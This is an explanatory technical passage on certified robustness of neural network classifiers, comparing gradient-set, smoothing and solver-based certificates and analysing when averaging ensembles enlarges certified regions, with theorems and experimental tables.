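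The program α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with a search. Where a bound is too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a certain ReLU active and one with it inactive. It won the international verification competitions of 2021 and 2022. In Pfrommer and colleagues' tests it was the only method to rival their ℓ1 certificates, but it needed a smaller network and took 6 to 9 seconds to check one radius. Its running time can grow exponentially with network size.

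Output bounds can certify changes that gradient sets cannot. In the earlier example h(z) = tanh(z) − 2, the gradient-set certificate covered changes to the right only up to a distance of 2, but a single interval calculation certifies every change.

A gradient set can also certify a prediction when separate bounds on each score cannot. Suppose the winner's score is max(0, x) + 1 and the rival's is max(0, x). For x between −2 and 2, separate intervals allow the rival's score to reach 2 while the winner's is only 1, so they fail. The score difference is always 1, so its gradient is zero everywhere, and the gradient set {0} certifies every change in x. More careful output bounds that cancel the shared term would also certify the prediction.

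An exact solver certifies P whenever P is safe, so gradient sets can't certify more. Petrov and colleagues concede that abstract interpretation and solvers might certify more than the paper's theory predicts, but add that these methods can't provide the same kind of general analysis. A solver's answer holds for only one network, one input and one set P, whereas gradient sets follow rules that hold for every classifier. For example, a smaller gradient set never certifies less, and every gradient of a sum of two functions is a gradient of one plus a gradient of the other. With such rules, one can prove theorems about whole families of classifiers without running any of them.

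How tight a simple certificate is also depends on whether the designer can choose the network. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary has tight Lipschitz certificates. A designer who only needs norm balls could therefore, in principle, train a network whose Lipschitz certificates neither solvers nor gradient sets would improve.

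### Shape, cost and certainty

| Method | Certified region | Work for each input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient set | can differ between δ and −δ | one forward pass, once the set is known | certain |
| Gaussian smoothing | ℓ2 ball | about 100,000 forward passes | probabilistic |
| ANCER | ellipsoid along the axes | smoothing, fitting and a memory search | probabilistic |
| RANCER | rotated ellipsoid | as ANCER, plus a Hessian and a stored matrix | probabilistic |
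| Noise generated from the image | stretched norm ball | smoothing plus two small networks | probabilistic, if the noise stays fixed |
| Feature-convex network | half-space, reported as a ball | one forward and one backward pass | certain, one class only |
| Abstract interpretation, linear relaxation | any P that the tool can represent | a bounding pass for each P | certain |
| Exact solver | any P that the solver can represent | exponential in the worst case | certain |

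A result is "certain" here only if the program handles rounding errors correctly. The small amount of computation in the first row excludes finding the gradient set, which is usually the hard part. If the set covers only a neighbourhood of one input, the next input needs a new one.

With output bounds, the user must choose P in advance. P can be asymmetric to match the attacker's options, such as a range of −0.3 to 0.1 for a pixel that is already bright. But the result applies only to that P, so finding a large safe region requires trying many choices of P. A gradient set gives a whole region at once, including directions the user did not think to test.

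Certificates for the same classifier, such as those from a gradient set, a linear relaxation and a solver, can be combined because a change is safe if any one of them covers it. Smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier, whose labels may differ from the original network's, so its regions can't be combined with those for the original. Each choice of noise in ANCER gives a different classifier, so the gains in certified accuracy reflect changes in the predictions as well as in the shape of the regions.

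## What does the theory show about ensembles of classifiers?

An ensemble combines several classifiers, usually by averaging their scores and predicting the class with the highest average. Ensembles are often more accurate than their members, and several papers had reported that they are also more robust. Petrov and colleagues developed S-Lipschitzness to find out whether averaging robust classifiers produces a more robust one, and how large the improvement can be.

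### Adding gradient sets

Suppose an ensemble has two members with weights α and 1 − α, and predicts class A. For one rival class, let U and V be the gradient sets of the members' score differences between A and the rival. Let a and b be the members' leads for A over the rival (negative if the rival is ahead).

The ensemble's score difference is the weighted average of the members' score differences. Its lead is therefore αa + (1 − α)b, and each of its gradients is α times a gradient in U plus 1 − α times a gradient in V. All such combinations form the weighted Minkowski sum αU ⊕ (1 − α)V, whose support function is the weighted average of ρ_U and ρ_V. So the rival can't overtake A as long as

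αρ_U(δ) + (1 − α)ρ_V(δ) ≤ αa + (1 − α)b.

This is Theorem 3 of Petrov and colleagues, and larger ensembles work the same way. Gradient sets are well suited to analyzing ensembles because one line of algebra combines the members' certificates into one for the ensemble and preserves the gradients' directions.

As in the class-wise mode, the Minkowski sum may combine gradients that never occur at the same input. Suppose two members classify a one-dimensional input into two classes, with score differences −1 + 2·max(0, x) and −1 + 2·min(0, x). Each has slopes 0 and 2, so at x = 0 each member's gradient set certifies δ ≤ 0.5. Their equal-weight average is x − 1, whose only slope is 1, so its gradient set certifies δ ≤ 1. Theorem 3 certifies only δ ≤ 0.5 for this average because it must allow slopes from 0 to 2. The theorems below concern the region certified by the members' gradient sets, which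 can be smaller than the region certified by the ensemble's own gradient set.

### Better than every member, worse, or in between

Petrov and colleagues distinguish three outcomes at a given input:

- The ensemble's region strictly contains the union of the members' regions.
- The ensemble's region lies strictly inside their intersection, so the ensemble loses changes that every member certifies.
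- The ensemble's region contains the intersection and lies within the union.

The list isn't complete. A region can extend beyond the union in one direction and fall short of it in another.

If the members agree on the top class, the second outcome is impossible (Proposition 6). A change δ that lies in both members' regions satisfies ρ_U(δ) ≤ a and ρ_V(δ) ≤ b for every rival class, and the weighted average of these two inequalities is the ensemble's condition.

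Suppose the members also agree on the runner-up, and we use the uniform mode, with one gradient set for all of a member's scores. Each region then has a single condition. If δ breaks both members' conditions, averaging them shows that it also breaks the ensemble's, so the ensemble can't certify anything outside the union of the members' regions. The third outcome therefore always holds (Theorem 4).

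When the members' gradient sets have the same shape, the ensemble's radius lies between theirs. In an example from the paper, two members have gaps of 1 and 0.75 and Lipschitz constants of 0.5 and 0.2, which give radii of 1 and 1.875. With equal weights the ensemble's radius is 1.25, so the second member alone gives the largest radius at that input.

Gradient sets of different shapes can make an ensemble useful even in this case. Suppose one member certifies the changes with 2|δ₁| + 0.5|δ₂| ≤ 1, and the other certifies the same region with the coordinates swapped. Each region is long and thin, and the largest ℓ1 ball inside it has radius 0.5. The equal-weight ensemble certifies |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ 0.8, an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.8. It certifies nothing outside the union of the members' regions, but it is certified against larger ℓ1 attacks than either member. Petrov and colleagues describe regions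 like the ensemble's as directionally balanced.

### Gains from different runners-up

An ensemble can beat all its members when they agree on the top class but have different runners-up:

| | A | B | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

If both members have the same gradient set in uniform mode, the size of each region is proportional to its gap, so the ensemble's region contains both members' regions. But the ensemble's gap depends on the weights, and falls to 0.30 when the first member's weight is 0.2. An ensemble normally uses the same weights for every input, so it can't use the best weights for each one.

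Proposition 8 gives conditions under which some choice of weights produces such a gain. Each member's runner-up class must trail the winning class by more in the other member, after dividing each lead by the Lipschitz constant of that score difference, and all remaining classes must have low scores. These conditions support a training method from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which rewards an ensemble when its members spread their non-winning scores differently.

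Even under ideal conditions, the gain is limited if each member's scores are non-negative and sum to 1. Let r̄ be the largest gap of any member. A member's top two scores add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r̄, so its top score is at most (1 + r̄)/2. The ensemble's top score has the same limit. That leaves at least (1 − r̄)/2 for the other K − 1 classes, and the largest of their scores is at least the average. The ensemble's gap is therefore at most

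r̄ + (1 − r̄)/2 − (1 − r̄)/(2(K − 1)).

This is Proposition 3. For r̄ = 0.6 and K = 10, the limit is 0.778. Nine members reach it if each gives the winner 0.8 and each gives the remaining 0.2 to a different rival. The possible gain shrinks as the best member improves. With ten classes:

| Best member's gap | Largest possible ensemble gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 2.04 |
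| 0.6 | 0.778 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.944 | 1.05 |

The gap is limited because the scores have a fixed total. If an ensemble averages raw scores without a fixed total, one member can put the other's runner-up arbitrarily far behind, so the gap has no limit.

Proposition 7 extends the limit to two members whose gradient sets have the same shape but different sizes. Let M be the smallest Lipschitz constant of any score difference involving the top class, and let Δ be the largest spread of these constants within one member. No gap exceeds 1, so the ensemble's radius is at most 1/M. The better member's radius is at least r/(M + Δ), where r is the smaller of the two members' gaps. The ensemble's radius therefore exceeds the better member's by at most 1/M − r/(M + Δ), which is small when the gaps are large and the constants are similar.

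### When members disagree on the top class

If two members predict different classes, some choice of weights gives the ensemble a gap of zero (Proposition 4). As we shift the weight from one member to the other, the ensemble's top class has to change at some point, where its two highest scores are equal. For example, members with scores (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) each have a gap of 0.6, but their equal-weight average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a gap of zero.

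Petrov and colleagues conclude that the certified region then shrinks to "no change at all". This is true in uniform mode if the gradient set has some width in every direction, but not for all gradient sets. For example, if the rival's score minus A's has slope 1 everywhere, every decrease in the input breaks the tie in A's favour, and the certificate still covers all decreases.

Requiring all members to agree on the top class would prevent the collapse, but it would also remove a main reason for using an ensemble. When all members predict the same class, the ensemble predicts it too, so it can't correct a member's mistake.

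### Experiments with smoothed networks

Petrov and colleagues tested four equal-weight ensembles of networks that Horváth, Müller and colleagues had trained and released with *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021). Three of the ensembles each contained six ResNet20s (20-layer image networks) and were tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The fourth contained three ResNet50s, which have 50 layers, and was tested on 500 ImageNet images.

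They smoothed each member with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and then averaged the smoothed scores. All members of an ensemble had the same σ and therefore the same Lipschitz constant, so comparing gaps was enough to compare certified radii. The table gives average gaps, with the best and worst members chosen separately for each image, followed by the share of images on which the ensemble did better than its best member or worse than its worst.

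| Ensemble | Best member | One fixed member | Ensemble | Worst member | Above best | Below worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.4% | 10.2% |

The 1.4% corresponds to seven images, all with gains far below the limit in Proposition 3. The ensemble had a larger gap than the fixed member on only 35.5% to 47.6% of images. Petrov and colleagues infer that picking a single member is better for robustness than using the ensemble.

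The data don't fully support that advice. When all members agree on the top class, the ensemble's gap is at least the weighted average of theirs, so the lower averages come from images on which the members disagree. At least one member must misclassify each of those images, but its gap still counts in full. In one example, three ResNet50s gave a picture of an overskirt three different labels, none correct. The smallest member gap was 0.21, and the ensemble's was 0.0076. On a CIFAR-10 image, six members split between "horse" and "deer", and the ensemble's gap was 0.0069. The paper suggests that low robustness may be appropriate for such ambiguous images. A comparison of certified robust accuracy would have counted robust predictions only if they were correct.

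The experiments also do not measure the gain from asymmetric gradient sets. Smoothing gave every member the same ℓ2 ball as its gradient set, and the weighted Minkowski sum of identical balls is the same ball. Every certified region was therefore an ℓ2 ball, and only the gaps could differ.

### Smoothing before or after averaging

Horváth and colleagues used the opposite order. For each noisy copy, they averaged the members' raw scores and used the average to choose one label, then counted the labels over all copies. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) also recommend this order in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, where they call it "Ensemble-before-Smoothing".

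The certified radius depends on whether we smooth the members before or after combining them. Suppose there are two classes and three members, each of which labels 80% of the noisy copies correctly, with independent errors. If we smooth first, every member has scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and so does their average. With K = 2, the limit in Proposition 3 is r̄, so averaging can't increase the certified radius. If the members instead take a majority vote on each copy, the vote is correct whenever at least two members are, which happens 89.6% of the time. With σ = 1, this raises the certified radius from 0.84 to 1.26. Proposition 3 doesn't limit this gain, because the resulting classifier isn't a weighted average of the smoothed members.

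Real networks make many of the same errors, so the gain is smaller. Horváth and colleagues model this by splitting the variance of the winner's lead into a part due to training and a part due to the noise. If ζ is the correlation between members, averaging k of them multiplies each part by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, which approaches ζ as k grows. A steadier lead puts the ensemble on the correct side of the boundary for more copies. They tested ensembles of ten 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and measured the average certified radius, counting a wrongly labelled image as zero:

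| Training method | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |

Ensembles helped in every case, contrary to what the smooth-first experiments would suggest. But they helped less with the two training methods that gave more robust single networks, which fits Petrov and colleagues' conclusion about robust ensemble members.

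Yang and colleagues found only a small gain from plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, the certified robust accuracy was 21.9% for a single network and 24.2% for an average of three. Training the members to have different gradients and large gaps raised it to 30.3%. Their analysis uses the members' gradients at the same input, where they can partly cancel. For example, two gradients of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length 0.71. Theorem 3 can't account for this cancellation if it uses only the same full ball for each member.

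### Ensemble results since 2023

Later experiments have mostly kept the average-first order. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) combined networks trained by different methods and derived weights that depend on the input. Its certified radii were up to 8% larger than SmoothAdv's and 15% larger than MACER's. Part of that gain comes from the paper's new training method.

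*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains ensembles of five networks, each with a different noise level, and gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. The paper compares CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, a weighted ensemble from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). On CIFAR-10 at radius 1 with σ = 1, the single network certified 11% of images, SWEEN 16% and CEAR 20%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures at radius 0.3 with σ = 0.25 were 13%, 14% and 24%. CEAR took about five times as long as the single network on CIFAR-10. It also changes how the members are trained, so averaging alone doesn't explain its higher certified accuracy.

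*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) combines certificates by applying several certification formulas to one smoothed network and keeping the largest radius. This never reduces the radius, and it adds almost no computation because all the formulas use the same noisy copies of the input.

A cascade instead runs several certified classifiers in order and returns the first certified label. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the cascade's guarantee can be false. At x, the first classifier may fail to certify its label, so the cascade returns the second classifier's certified label. At x + δ, the first classifier may certify a different label, so the cascade's output changes even though both certificates are correct.
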